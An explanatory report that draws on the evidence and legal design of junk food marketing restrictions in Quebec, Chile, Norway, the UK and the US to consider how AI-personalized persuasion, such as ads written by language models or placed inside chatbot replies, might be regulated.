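# Lessons from regulating junk food marketing for AI-personalized persuasion

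## What do junk food marketing and AI-personalized persuasion have in common?

Junk food marketing promotes food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar, which regulators call HFSS food. Governments have restricted it for more than forty years, mainly to protect children. Some ban ads for these products from daytime television or schools, and others ban cartoon characters on the packaging. AI-personalized persuasion is much newer. It uses messages that an AI system chooses, writes or adapts for one person to change what that person thinks or does, such as what they buy, how they vote or what habits they form. The few rules aimed at it are recent, so several writers have looked to food regulation for a precedent.

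### The vocabulary of food marketing

Marketing includes more than advertising. *More than a Nuisance* (Harris and Taillie, 2024), a review of research on children and food marketing, defines marketing as all the activities that create, communicate and deliver products, including product development, market research, packaging and where products are placed in shops. Advertising is the part in which a company pays to promote its products through media such as television, print or websites. US food companies spend about $1.8 billion a year on marketing to people under 18, according to industry data collected by the Federal Trade Commission. Traditional media, chiefly television, account for 39% of this spending. Toys in children's meals, licensed film characters, sponsorships and similar promotions account for another 40%, marketing inside schools for 8%, and digital media for 7%, a share that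 Harris and Taillie describe as small but growing. A rule that covered only television ads would therefore not apply to more than half of this spending.

In 2010 the World Health Organization asked governments to reduce children's exposure to unhealthy food marketing and the power of that marketing. Exposure is how much marketing a person sees and how often. A boy who spends two hours every evening watching a gaming stream sponsored by an energy drink has high exposure to that brand. Power is how strongly the marketing's content and techniques influence the person who sees it. A cereal box with a favorite cartoon character on the front has more power over a five-year-old than the same box with plain lettering.

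Targeting means choosing who gets a message and when. For example, a fast-food chain's app can use a phone's location to send an offer to someone walking near a restaurant. Tailoring means changing what the message says. *Use of artificial intelligence to enable dark nudges* (Brooks, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) cites documents from Yum! Brands, the company behind KFC, that describe using facial recognition to narrow the items on a menu board based on the customer's estimated age, sex and apparent mood.

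Paid media is space that a company buys from someone else, such as a burger chain's thirty-second television spot. Owned media is everything the company runs itself, including its site, accounts, emails, notifications and apps, such as the same chain's ordering app with its loyalty points and lunchtime reminders. Brand advertising promotes a company or range without showing an identifiable restricted product, such as an ad with the Coca-Cola logo but no can of Coke. Whether a product is restricted usually depends on a nutrient profile model, a formula that gives the product a score based on its nutrients, with a pass mark.

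### What AI adds

Older advertising software could choose which ready-made ad a person saw, but a generative model can write a new ad for each person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) describes how a toothpaste company might do this. Software estimates a customer's personality from browsing records, demographic data and social media activity. It then gives the profile to a language model and tells it to write an ad for, say, an extraverted 33-year-old man who would pay up to $6. The whole process is automatic, so the ad can reach him without an employee having to read it.

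### Why the two raise the same worry

The case for comparing junk food marketing with AI-personalized persuasion is that in both, a seller gains from a choice that may harm the buyer, knows more than the buyer, and deals with some buyers who are far easier to influence than others. Each of these conditions is common by itself. A mechanic knows more about a car than its driver does, and a parent coaxing a child to eat carrots uses the child's suggestibility for the child's own good. When all three hold, the usual reasons for leaving buyers to look after themselves are weaker, because the seller is best placed to spot a bad choice and also profits from it.

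Junk food marketing and AI-personalized persuasion can both involve a conflict of interest between the persuader and the person being persuaded. Harris and Taillie report that leading US packaged food and drink brands spent $3.0 billion on advertising in 2021, and that less than 5% of it promoted products in healthier categories. Only one fruit or vegetable brand advertised at all, and it spent $5,000. AI companies are acquiring a similar conflict as they sell advertising. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report on marketing to children for the US advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, found that seven of nine large technology companies were confirmed or likely to place ads inside AI chat, to use chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. Walmart has tested paid placements in the replies of its shopping assistant, Sparky, so that a shopper who asks for a good protein powder gets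 the name of a brand that paid to appear. Some AI-personalized persuasion doesn't involve this conflict. For example, a health service that uses a chatbot to persuade smokers to quit has nothing to gain from harming them.

Sellers have a greater knowledge advantage over buyers with AI than they had with food. A snack company learns what the average buyer likes by testing recipes and packets on panels of tasters, while the buyer sees only the finished packet. A chatbot's operator can learn about each customer from that person's own words. Kopp's example is Rose Amber, an advisor that the cosmetics company Fenty Beauty launched on WhatsApp in April 2026 and designed to feel "like a text from a friend". A teenager can tell it about her skin and receive product recommendations. Since December 2025, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has used people's interactions with its AI tools to personalize ads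 and content across its apps. Kopp argues that saying little is only a partial defense, because a model trained on millions of other users can sort a newcomer into a type within seconds.

Early theories held that children learn to recognize and resist persuasion by about age 12. Harris and Taillie describe later work in which the ability to recognize and understand advertising does not reach adult levels until about 16. They also describe a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) in which having more of this ability did not protect people under 18 from ads for unhealthy products. Their explanation is that much marketing works by building pleasant associations, and that to resist it, a person must notice the message, understand its effect, have the mental capacity to push back, and want to do so.

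An ad inside a conversation is harder to recognize. In a study Kopp cites, only 35.2% of adults who used a chatbot with ads woven into its answers believed they could identify advertising. However, every persuasion experiment Kopp found used adults. The claim that children are especially open to AI persuasion is a reasonable inference from research on advertising and child development, but nobody has tested it directly.

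### Who has drawn the comparison

The most explicit version of this argument is *Food Industry Excess Offers a Warning on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of US consumer groups. It claims that food companies have already turned technology against their customers, and points to a lawsuit in which the San Francisco City Attorney accuses large manufacturers of engineering and marketing ultra-processed food to encourage overeating. It argues that AI marketing lets the same companies go further, and that they have a strong incentive to do so because healthy diets earn them little. The Federation cites an estimate that ultra-processed food generated over half of the $2.9 trillion that listed food companies have paid to shareholders since 1962. It concludes that deference to the food industry led to a public health crisis and that policymakers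 should not repeat the mistake with AI.

The Federation's best evidence on AI is about prices. The grocery delivery app Instacart, which bought an AI pricing company in 2022, charged some customers as much as 23% more than others for identical products, according to Consumer Reports. It dropped the scheme after a public outcry. Instacart was using software against its own customers, but charging people more is not the same as persuading them, and the Federation gives no case in which AI marketing led anyone to eat worse.

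In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Big Food, Big Tech and Big AI with Michael Moss* (2023), technology critic Tristan Harris interviews Moss, the journalist who wrote *Salt Sugar Fat*, a book about processed food companies. The Center's summary claims that the food and technology industries both manipulate basic human instincts and have far more power and resources than their customers. Food engineers look for a recipe's "bliss point", the level of sweetness or salt that people like best. Software engineers similarly run A/B tests, showing different versions of a product to different users and keeping the one that performs best.

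The Center attributes the problem to a failure of coordination, not to wicked companies. In *I'm Michael Moss*, Moss recalls a private meeting in Minneapolis on April 8, 1999, at which insiders begged the heads of the largest food companies to stop making so many people sick. The executives put the matter off. A company that cut sugar on its own could expect to lose customers to those that did not. The Center acknowledges "notable differences" between processed food and AI but does not name them.

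These two comparisons are easy to confuse, but they lead to different lessons. The Center compares digital products to snacks, since both are engineered to be hard to put down, and so it recommends taxes on unhealthy food and transparency rules for technology. The Consumer Federation compares AI to the ads. The track record of food marketing rules is mostly relevant to the Federation's comparison.

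Brooks and colleagues come closest to an academic comparison of the two, though they document an overlap and do not argue from an analogy. They read the annual reports and websites of twelve leading food and drink companies, covering roughly 2014 to 2019, and found at least one use of AI or a related technology to influence customers at eleven of them. McDonald's changed its drive-through menu boards with the weather and the time of day, and suggested extra items based on what the customer had already chosen. PepsiCo's online store prompted a shopper who had picked hummus to add pita chips. Brooks and colleagues call these "dark nudges", small changes to the setting of a choice that exploit mental shortcuts to sell harmful products. They note that their method cannot establish whether the AI versions work better than the old ones. The companies also had reason to make their technology sound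 effective, since they were describing it partly to investors.

*Rethinking public health in the digital food era*, a more recent article, describes the same practices on food delivery platforms, which repeatedly recommend past purchases and label unhealthy items as popular. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, argues that algorithms will eventually need to be regulated like food and drugs. Its model is the safety testing that the US Food and Drug Administration requires, rather than limits on marketing.

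### The main doubt

A laboratory can measure the sugar in a chocolate bar, and any other laboratory should get the same figure, whoever eats the bar. No comparable test exists for a message. The same words about a loan may help one reader and ruin another, and an AI system may write a message that only one person ever sees. If rules on junk food marketing work because nutrients can be measured, little of that experience carries over to AI-personalized persuasion.

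The objection is partly right, but it overstates what the food rules measure. They score the product and then restrict ads for it. This makes them proxy rules, which ban something easy to check in place of the harm itself. Regulators could use the same approach wherever an AI system sells something they can classify, such as food high in fat, sugar or salt, a gambling account or a high-interest loan. Some food rules don't consider nutrients at all. Norway, Sweden and Quebec bar marketing of any commercial product in media directed at children, whatever it contains. The objection is strongest where there is no product to classify, such as when a chatbot changes someone's political opinions or persuades a lonely user to keep talking.

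### Measuring a rule without an experiment

Governments seldom assign advertising bans at random, the way researchers assign drugs in a medical trial, so researchers have to estimate a ban's effects from observational data.

The simplest method is to compare exposure before and after a restriction. After Chile began restricting the marketing of unhealthy food in 2016, children's exposure to television ads for it fell by 57%. The total fall reached 73% after Chile extended the television ban to all programs between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Olstad and Boyland (2023), in *Towards effective restriction of unhealthy food marketing to children*, cite the difference as a sign that the daytime ban did more than the earlier one, which covered only programs with large child audiences. But children have also been moving from television to phones, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

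What researchers need is the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. One way to build it is to study the trend before the rule began and project it forward. Another is to follow a comparison group, a similar place or set of people that the rule did not cover. Many studies use both. Suppose households in a city that bans junk food ads bought 1,000 calories of sweets a week before the ban and 900 after it, while households in a similar city without a ban went from 1,000 to 960. The estimate is the change in the first city minus the change in the second:

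(900 − 1,000) − (960 − 1,000) = −60 calories a week

Purchases fell by 100 calories, but they would probably have fallen by 40 without the ban, so the ban's estimated effect is a reduction of 60. A ban can also succeed while purchases rise, if they would have risen faster without it.

This comparison assumes that the two cities would have followed the same trend without the ban. If they did so in the years before it, the assumption is more believable, though not proven. Researchers must also look for other changes that happened at the same time. Chile's law introduced marketing limits together with warning labels and a ban on selling the same products in schools, so it is hard to attribute a fall in purchases there to the marketing limits alone.

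Because studies look at a sample of households, each estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. An estimate of 60 fewer calories with an interval from 20 to 100 fewer suggests a real reduction, though its size is uncertain. If the interval ran from 130 fewer to 10 more, the data would also be compatible with no effect. That would not show that the ban failed, because the study might have been too small to detect a reduction.

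Percentages also need care. In Chile, the share of breakfast cereals with child-directed marketing on the packet fell from 50% to 15%. That is a fall of 35 percentage points, or 70 percent of the original share. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds twice as large. The baseline matters too. In the example of the two cities, the ban cut purchases by 6 percent relative to the counterfactual of 960 calories, while purchases were 10 percent below their level before the ban.

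These methods work only if someone outside the company can see the marketing to count it. Researchers can record a television channel and list its ads. Ads that differ from one phone to the next are much harder to collect. Harris and Taillie call this a substantial obstacle to studying digital food marketing, even without an AI system writing a separate message for each person.

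## Does food marketing change what people eat?

Limits on junk food marketing make sense only if the marketing changes what people eat. Most of the evidence that it does comes from experiments in which researchers show children a few minutes of food ads, offer them snacks and weigh what is left. The researchers then compare how much the children ate with how much children eat after ads for toys or phones. *Television advertisements for high-sugar foods and beverages* reports one such trial, in which 101 British children aged 8 to 10 watched ads for sugary food on one occasion and toy ads on another. They ate 48.6 calories more after the food ads (95% interval 13.5 to 83.7).

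### Pooling the experiments

Boyland, Muc and colleagues (2025), in *Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults*, searched for studies added to databases between October 2014 and January 2021. They included 82 studies, 37 of them randomized trials, and could combine the results of 23. Each study compared marketing for unhealthy food with no marketing, weaker marketing or marketing for something else. Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, funded the review.

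For choosing unhealthy or advertised food, the pooled odds ratio was 2.45. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 50 of every 100 children pick crisps over fruit when they have seen no food ads. Their odds are 50 to 50, or 1. Food marketing raises the odds to 2.45, and the share of children who pick crisps becomes

2.45 ÷ (1 + 2.45) = 0.71

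or 71 in every 100. If only 20 in 100 would have picked crisps anyway, the same ratio raises the number to 38. The interval runs from 1.41 to 4.27, so in the first example the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 59 and 81. Some single trials found much less. In one, 80% of children aged 5 to 9 chose an unhealthy meal when it came with a toy, and 71% did so without the toy.

The pooled standardized mean difference in the amount people ate was 0.311, with an interval from 0.185 to 0.437. This measure divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which describes how much people vary. Appetites vary a lot, so the effect is hard to see in any one child. A randomly chosen person who saw food marketing would have a 58% chance of eating more than a randomly chosen person who didn't, compared with 50% if marketing had no effect. Harris and Taillie cite a meta-analysis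 that found people ate about 60 extra calories after less than five minutes of marketing, roughly the amount in fourteen Smarties.

The studies disagreed with one another a good deal. Statisticians measure this with I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies and not chance. It was 53% for consumption and 93% for choice, and Boyland, Muc and colleagues count anything from 50% up as substantial. Some of the choice studies asked people to point at pictures, and others let them pick up real food. The figure of 2.45 is therefore an average of quite different effects, and a poor prediction for any particular ad. Of the twelve randomized trials of television ads with children, five found an effect on at least one outcome and eight found none on at least one. (One trial did both.)

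Two of the trials tested simple forms of personalization. Putting a child's name on the label raised the odds of choosing a less healthy drink by a factor of 2.34. Matching the race of the actors in a commercial to the race of its 14-year-old viewers did not change how likely the viewers were to buy the product.

Most of the randomized trials raised some concern about bias, usually because the researchers had not fully described how they assigned people to groups. The review team also checked for selective reporting. When a field publishes mainly chance findings, the significant results tend to cluster just under the cutoff for significance. The pooled studies did not show that pattern, which points to a real effect.

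### Ads that show only the brand

UK law exempts ads that show a brand but no restricted product, so it matters whether those ads also work. *Impact of food, beverage, and alcohol brand marketing on consumptive behaviors* (Boyland, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies, three of them about alcohol. Children mostly preferred branded food to the same food in plain packaging, or were more likely to choose it. Adults liked drinks more when they knew the brand. But the pooled effect on consumption, from five studies, was not statistically significant.

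The pooled result is weak evidence that brand marketing has no effect on eating. The estimate was 0.30, almost exactly the figure for food marketing in general, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.67 because there were only five studies and their results differed. The data are compatible with no effect, and also with one twice as large as that of ordinary food marketing. All five studies compared branded packaging with plain packaging, so they tested what happens when people already have the food in front of them. They provide little evidence about a logo on a football shirt or in a video feed. The team still concluded that governments should restrict brand marketing, which goes further than its results. Two of its members work for the campaign group Bite Back 2030.

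A newer trial tested brand ads directly. Boyland, Coates and colleagues, in *The impact of food advertising on children's daily energy intake* (2026), showed 240 children aged 7 to 15 in Merseyside, north-west England, five minutes of food ads on one day and five minutes of other ads on another. Some children saw only product ads, and others saw only brand ads. At lunch, about two hours later, the children in the brand group ate more on the day they had seen food ads, with a standardized difference of 0.32. The interval, from 0.01 to 0.62, barely excludes zero. At the snack straight after the ads, the difference was 0.25 and the interval included zero. The researchers had also made some of the brand ads by editing the food out of product ads. This is the first direct sign that brand ads make children eat more, but another team needs to repeat the trial with more children.

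### Why the ads work

The oldest explanation is that children under about 12 can't yet recognize and resist persuasion, and it treats persuasion as an argument that people consciously consider. On this view, advertising to these children is inherently unfair. Many food marketing rules protect only children below that age.

Teenagers can usually recognize an ad, but they are vulnerable to it in other ways. Harris and Taillie describe adolescents as more sensitive to rewards than younger children, worse at holding back impulses, and more concerned with what their friends think. A soft drink ad featuring a popular musician exploits all three traits. In brain-imaging studies, food commercials activated regions involved in attention, reward and habit, and teenagers with stronger reward responses went on to eat more and gain more weight. One study found that teenagers who responded more strongly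 to fast-food commercials for salads ate more unhealthy food afterwards, but not more healthy food.

Teenagers seem to be about as susceptible to food marketing as younger children. Reviews of eating experiments have found no significant difference between the two age groups, and age made no difference in the Merseyside study. Harris and Taillie suggest that adolescents may be even easier to influence, but the eating experiments don't show this. A rule that stops protecting children at 12 therefore has little support in this research.

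An ad can also work as a cue, much as the smell of a bakery does. After people have seen a logo or heard a jingle often enough alongside food they enjoy, it can set off a craving even if they believe none of the ad's claims. This would explain why an ad for a salad might lead someone to eat a burger.

If ads work partly as cues, knowing that an ad is an ad should give little protection. The Merseyside researchers told the children they were about to see ads and asked them to pay close attention because a memory game would follow. The children still ate more. The warning may have weakened the effect, but the trial couldn't test this because every child was warned. Two experiments found that television ads did not change how much adults ate, but in the pooled data the effects on adults and children did not differ significantly. A few studies suggest that knowing more about nutrition helps protect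 people. If AI-written ads work in the same way, a "sponsored" label on a chatbot's reply would be a weak safeguard.

### Do ads only move buyers between brands?

The food and advertising industries have long responded to this research by arguing that nearly everyone already buys chocolate, so a chocolate company advertises to win customers from its rivals. On this view, a ban would change which bar people buy, but not how much chocolate they eat.

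The pooled result on choice doesn't answer this question, because some trials offered the advertised snack alongside a similar one. In one such trial, people who had seen a film with a product placement were more likely to pick that brand over a competitor, as the industry would predict.

The industry can't easily explain the results on consumption as brand switching, because children ate more of foods that the ads never mentioned. In *Sustained impact of energy-dense TV and online food advertising* (2018), Norman, Kelly and colleagues ran six-day holiday camps in Australia for 160 children aged 7 to 12. They chose ads for foreign products that Australian supermarkets didn't stock, and none of the advertised brands was among the snacks. Children who saw the television ads and played an online game built around a breakfast cereal still ate more. In Merseyside, the food came in plain bowls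 and differed from anything in the ads.

In these experiments, though, the food was free and no parent was in charge of it. A family with a fixed shopping budget may respond to ads mainly by changing brands. Boyland, Muc and colleagues describe a simulation of Coca-Cola's advertising in which more spending on ads for regular Coke raised demand for it and reduced demand for Diet Coke. But when the model included the possibility that ads for one brand help the company's other brands, spending on Diet Coke ads raised demand for both drinks.

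The industry also argues as if all switching were harmless. A shopper who switches from one chocolate bar to another eats about the same, but one who switches from an apple to a chocolate bar eats less healthily. According to Harris and Taillie, more than 80% of US food advertising spending promotes fast food, sugary drinks, candy and ultra-processed snacks. When ads persuade people to switch between kinds of food, the switch is therefore mostly toward unhealthy ones.

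### From one snack to a year's diet

An extra 60 calories matters little if a child eats 60 fewer at the next meal. In the Australian camps, the children who saw the television ads and played the game did not eat less at lunch to make up for their larger snack, and ate about 46 more calories a day. In Merseyside, the children exposed to food ads ate 59 more calories at the snack and 73 more at lunch. Parents' records of that evening's food show no sign that the children cut down, but the records cover only 135 of the test days, too few for a proper comparison. Neither trial measured whether the children ate less later in the week.

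The larger difficulty is that the trials showed children about ten times as much junk food advertising as they normally see in a day. Children in the trials watched five minutes of ads in one sitting, while the UK government estimated in 2020 that an average child saw 0.47 minutes a day, 0.25 on television and 0.22 online.

The government bridged this gap by multiplication. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport, in *Introducing a 2100-0530 watershed on TV and online restriction for paid advertising* (2021), took the extra calories per minute of ads from a meta-analysis and multiplied them by the minutes that a ban would remove. A rough version of the sum is easy to do. The 60 extra calories followed an average of 4.4 minutes of ads, or about 14 calories a minute. For online ads, this gives

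14 × 0.22 ≈ 3 calories a day

which is close to the 2.84 that the government had calculated for an online ban. The method assumes that 13 seconds of ads has one-twentieth of the effect of 4.4 minutes, which trials with five-minute exposures can't confirm.

The department then assumed that children would not eat more at other meals to compensate, that companies would not cut prices, and that the children would keep eating less for the rest of their lives. It acknowledged that all three assumptions were uncertain. Its best estimate of the net benefit of the television and online rules was £1.6 billion, with a range from a loss of £627 million to a gain of £3.6 billion.

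The best-known figure from this work comes from the UK government's *Equality assessment introducing further advertising restrictions on TV and online*, which estimated that the rules could remove "up to" 7.2 billion calories from children's diets each year. Shared among the UK's roughly 12 million children under 16, that is about 600 calories a year each, or fewer than two a day. The government warned against using such an average, because the rules could affect some children much more than others. In March 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Why we are taking action on less healthy food and drink* described the rules as already "removing an estimated 7.2 billion calories" a year, without "up to". But the figure is a forecast, which the government says officials calculated by multiplying the predicted reduction by the number of children they expected the rules to influence.

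Advertisers think even an estimate of two calories a day is too high. Four of their trade bodies commissioned SLG Economics' *Review of the government's proposals for introducing a total ban* (2020), which cut the estimate for an online ban from 2.84 calories a day to 0.13. Over a year, that is less than half a glass of skimmed milk. The reduction came partly from allowing for ads that children never look at, ads that would move to television, and children making up the calories at later meals. The camps and the Merseyside trial are evidence against this last adjustment, at least within the same day.

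Most of the dispute is about how many ads children see. *HFSS advertising restrictions IAB consultation response*, from the digital advertising trade body IAB UK, cites an estimate of less than half a second a day online, compared with the government's estimate of 13 seconds. Using half a second in the calculation above gives about 0.1 calories a day, close to SLG Economics' answer, without changing the assumed effect of each minute.

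SLG Economics also points out that children's exposure to junk food ads on television fell by more than 70% between 2005 and 2017, but childhood obesity did not. However, obesity might have risen further without that drop, and children were spending more time online during those years.

The government's estimate may also be too low, because a trial that ends at lunchtime can't detect tastes and habits that build up over years. In one observational study that Boyland, Muc and colleagues reviewed, children with greater exposure to television food ads had 1.59 times the odds of being overweight or obese, and those with greater exposure to digital ads had 1.79 times the odds. But studies like this often rely on people remembering which ads they saw, and they can't rule out that children who see more ads differ in other ways, perhaps by exercising less. The review team found only eight studies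 that measured body weight, and did not pool them. Studies of families living under real advertising bans are a more direct test.

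## How do food marketing rules decide what is banned?

Nobody can easily tell whether one commercial changed what one child ate, so lawmakers base rules on things that are easier to check. They have to choose which products, media, hours and selling techniques a rule covers, whom it protects, and who pays the fine. Quebec, Chile, Norway and the UK have made these choices differently.

| Law | Products covered | What the law bans |
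|---|---|---|
| Quebec, since April 1980 | Every commercial product | Advertising directed at children under 13 |
| Chile, since June 2016 | Food and drink above limits for calories, sugar, saturated fat or sodium | Advertising directed at children under 14, and since 2018 nearly all ads on television and in cinemas from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. |
| Norway, since October 2025 | Listed types of food and drink, some only above nutrient limits | Marketing particularly aimed at children under 18 |
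| UK, since January 2026 | Less healthy food: HFSS products in 13 listed groups | Ads for identifiable products on television from 5:30 a.m. to 9 p.m., and in paid online media at any hour |

### Which products?

Quebec bans commercial advertising directed at people under 13, with some exceptions (Government of Canada, 1986). The same rule applies to a toy car and a chocolate bar, so nobody has to analyze a product to decide whether its ads are banned. The ban also stops companies from advertising apples to children, though a public campaign for healthy habits is legal if it doesn't promote a brand.

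Chile restricts marketing for any food that exceeds at least one of four limits. The final limits, which Chile phased in by 2019, are 275 calories, 10 grams of sugar, 4 grams of saturated fat and 400 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams of solid food, with lower limits for drinks (Dillman Carpentier, Mediano Stoltze and colleagues, 2023, *Restricting child-directed ads is effective*). Foods with no added sugar, sodium or saturated fat are exempt, so a company can advertise plain almonds despite their calories.

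Norway's rules cover all sweets, cakes, ice cream and soft drinks, but cover breakfast cereals, yogurt and fast food only when they fail nutrient thresholds.

In the UK, the rules cover a product only if it belongs to one of the 13 groups and fails a nutrient profile model. The Food Standards Agency developed the model in 2004–05 to help the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, decide which food advertisements to keep out of children's television. Under the Department of Health's *Nutrient Profiling Technical Guidance* (2011), a product gets up to 10 points each for the energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium in 100 grams. It then loses up to 5 points each for fiber, for protein, and for its content of fruit, vegetables and nuts. A food fails with a score of 4 or more, and a drink fails with 1 or more.

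One of the guidance's examples is a fruit and nut cereal bar with 30 grams of dried fruit per 100 grams. The model counts the weight of dried fruit twice, so the bar's fruit content is 60 ÷ (60 + 70), or 46%.

| Content per 100 g | Amount | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,504 kJ | 4 |
| Saturated fat | 1.4 g | 1 |
| Sugar | 35.7 g | 7 |
| Sodium | 0 mg | 0 |
| Fruit, vegetables and nuts | 46% | −1 |
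| Fiber | 4.8 g | −5 |
| Protein | 4.3 g | 0 |
| **Score** | | **6** |

The bar fails. Its protein would normally take off 2 points, but the bar has 12 points for energy, fat, sugar and sodium, and a product with 11 or more gets no credit for protein unless it is more than 80% fruit, vegetables or nuts.

Suppose the manufacturer cut the sugar to 27 grams and changed nothing else. The sugar would then score 5, the four unhealthy items would total 10, and the protein would count:

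(4 + 1 + 5 + 0) − (1 + 5 + 2) = 2

The bar would pass. With 28 grams of sugar it would score 5 and fail, because its unhealthy items would total 11 points and it would lose its protein credit. A single gram can therefore determine whether a company may advertise a product. This is partly deliberate because the government wants companies to change their recipes.

The results can look odd. In the guidance, a fruit fromage frais with 13.4 grams of sugar per 100 grams scores 0 and passes, because its protein cancels out its sugar. A raspberry and cranberry drink with 10.3 grams scores 2 and fails. Butter easily fails the points test, but the 2026 rules don't restrict its ads because it is not in any of the 13 groups.

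The government published an updated model in January 2026 but had not yet applied it to policy. According to the British Nutrition Foundation, the new model counts free sugars (mainly added sugars and those in juice, honey and syrup) instead of total sugar, and changes the points for energy and fiber.

### Which audience?

Most food marketing laws protect only younger children, although the eating experiments found teenagers about as susceptible. Sing and Backholer (2023), in *Strengthening Global Legislative Actions to Protect Children from the Harmful Impacts*, attribute this partly to the practical objection that nobody can tell an ad aimed at a 17-year-old from one aimed at an 18-year-old. Canada's federal government lowered the age limit from 17 to 13 while preparing its bill on food advertising.

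A law that bans ads directed at children also needs a way to identify those ads. Quebec considers what the product is, how the ad presents it, and when or where the ad appears. *Publicité destinée aux enfants de moins de 13 ans* (2012), a guide from the province's consumer protection office (Office de la protection du consommateur), illustrates these criteria with invented cases. In one, a dairy hands out a coloring book with coupons for strawberry milk at a children's day camp. The cover says "for parents", but the ad is still illegal because both the milk and the book appeal to children. Companies have much more freedom to advertise cleaning products, which don't interest children.

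Chile's first decree, the Ministerio de Salud's *Modifica Decreto Supremo Nº 977, de 1996, Reglamento Sanitario de los Alimentos* (2015), lists the signs of a child-directed ad. They include cartoons, toys, children's music, children's voices, fantastic claims about the product, and scenes of school or play. Officials who classify an ad this way must give reasons. For restricted foods, the decree also bans free toys and any games, contests or apps aimed at under-14s. Separately, it bans ads for these foods on any program or website that is aimed at under-14s or where under-14s make up more than 20% of the audience.

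Audience shares are easy to calculate, but a rule based on them can miss programs that reach more children. For example, a 20% threshold would cover a cartoon with 50,000 viewers, 60% of them children, but not a talent show with 2 million viewers, 8% of them children. The cartoon reaches 30,000 children, while the talent show reaches 160,000. Quebec's office uses 15% as its usual marker for television, but it may treat an ad as directed at children when children make up only 10% of a very large audience.

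### Which hours and media?

A ban based on time of day avoids most of these arguments. Chile added one in 2018, under a second decree from the Ministerio de Salud (2017). From 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., restricted foods can't appear in television or cinema advertising, even in ads aimed at adults. During broadcasts of sports, cultural and charity events, a company may still show its product's name or brand, as long as the ad isn't aimed at children and doesn't show anyone eating, and the company isn't the event's only organizer or funder.

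The UK also used to rely on a rule against advertising products high in fat, salt or sugar in any medium where more than 25% of the audience was under 16. That rule still applies, but since January 5, 2026 it has been illegal to advertise less healthy food on television before 9 p.m., however few children are watching. Paid online ads for these foods are banned at all times, because people of all ages use the same services at all hours. Sing and Backholer recommend this approach, with time limits for television, complete bans online, and judgments about appeal to children only for other marketing, such as packaging.

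The UK ban applies only if the product is identifiable, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) explains as meaning that people in the UK could reasonably be expected to recognize that the ad is for that product. The regulator judges this from the perspective of an average, reasonably observant consumer, and considers how long the product appears and whether it is in the foreground. The ban exempts brand advertising, companies with fewer than 250 employees, companies' own media, radio and billboards.

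Norway's law applies across media, but only to marketing particularly aimed at children. The Norwegian government's *Regulations on the prohibition of the marketing of certain foods* (2025) always count three practices as aimed at children: giving them samples, running competitions open to under-18s, and advertising in cinemas before films for under-13s that start before 6:30 p.m. Officials judge other marketing by the product's appeal, the design, time and place of the ad, the people in it, and any gifts or games. Companies also may not encourage adults to buy restricted products for children. Packaging, ordinary shop displays and much sponsorship are exempt.

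### Who is liable, and who enforces the rules?

Quebec can hold the widest range of parties liable, including the company that orders an ad, the agency that designs it and the station that broadcasts it. A company faces a fine of 2,000 to 100,000 Canadian dollars on each count, doubled for a repeat offense, and an executive who knew about the ad can be fined personally. The consumer protection office can send a warning or negotiate a promise to stop before it prosecutes.

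Norway makes businesses that make, sell or market food responsible for following its ban on marketing unhealthy food and drinks to children, but excludes broadcasters and video platforms. Its Directorate of Health can order a company to correct a breach. Fines will begin in January 2027, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Health and Care Services' *Norway introduces ban on marketing of unhealthy food and drinks towards children* (2025).

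In the UK, advertisers are responsible for their paid online ads. Payment doesn't have to be money, so a chocolate company that sends free bars to an influencer is probably covered. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's industry-funded advertising regulator, enforces the rules and uses an AI system to search for illegal ads. A company that claims an exemption has to prove that it qualifies.

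### The American path

The United States nearly had a broad law first. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed restricting television advertising to children. Westen (2006), the official who ran the plan, describes it in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. It would have banned all television ads to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell something. For children of about 8 to 11, it would have banned ads for very sugary products that damage teeth.

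Unlike Quebec's legislature, which simply set an age limit that same year, the Commission had to show that the advertising broke existing law. It relied mainly on "unfairness", a standard with few precedents, and less on "deception", which was better established but narrower (Foote and Mnookin, *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, 1980). The expert testimony ran to 60,000 pages and the oral testimony to another 6,000, according to CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids and of trying to stymie it* (2017).

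Broadcasters, advertisers, and food and toy companies fought the plan, partly on free speech grounds. *Stoning the National Nanny* (Pertschuk, 1981), a later lecture by the Commission's chairman, takes its title from a newspaper editorial that warned the proposal "would turn the agency into a great national nanny". In 1980 Congress withdrew the Commission's power to make rules against unfair advertising to children, and the Commission abandoned the plan the following year. It could still pursue individual deceptive ads, but it had to prove a case against each one.

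Since then, the United States has relied largely on voluntary company pledges. Through the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, which began in 2006, large companies pledge that in media aimed at young children they will advertise only products that meet certain nutrition criteria. The industry program sets those criteria.

New Zealand's code shows how much can depend on definitions. The advertising industry there revised its rules in 2017 and defined children's peak viewing time as the hours when children make up at least 25% of the audience. In *Impact of a voluntary industry code for advertising food to children*, Shen, Mackay and colleagues (2022) examined audiences for the three most popular free television channels in 2018. Children aged 5 to 13 never made up more than 13.4% of viewers, so no hour met the definition. The number of children watching on weekdays peaked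 at about 62,700, between 7 and 7:30 in the evening.

Unhealthy products fell from 76% of weekday food ads in 2015 to 64% in 2018, but the code may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group and compared different seasons, and advertisers may have been moving online anyway.

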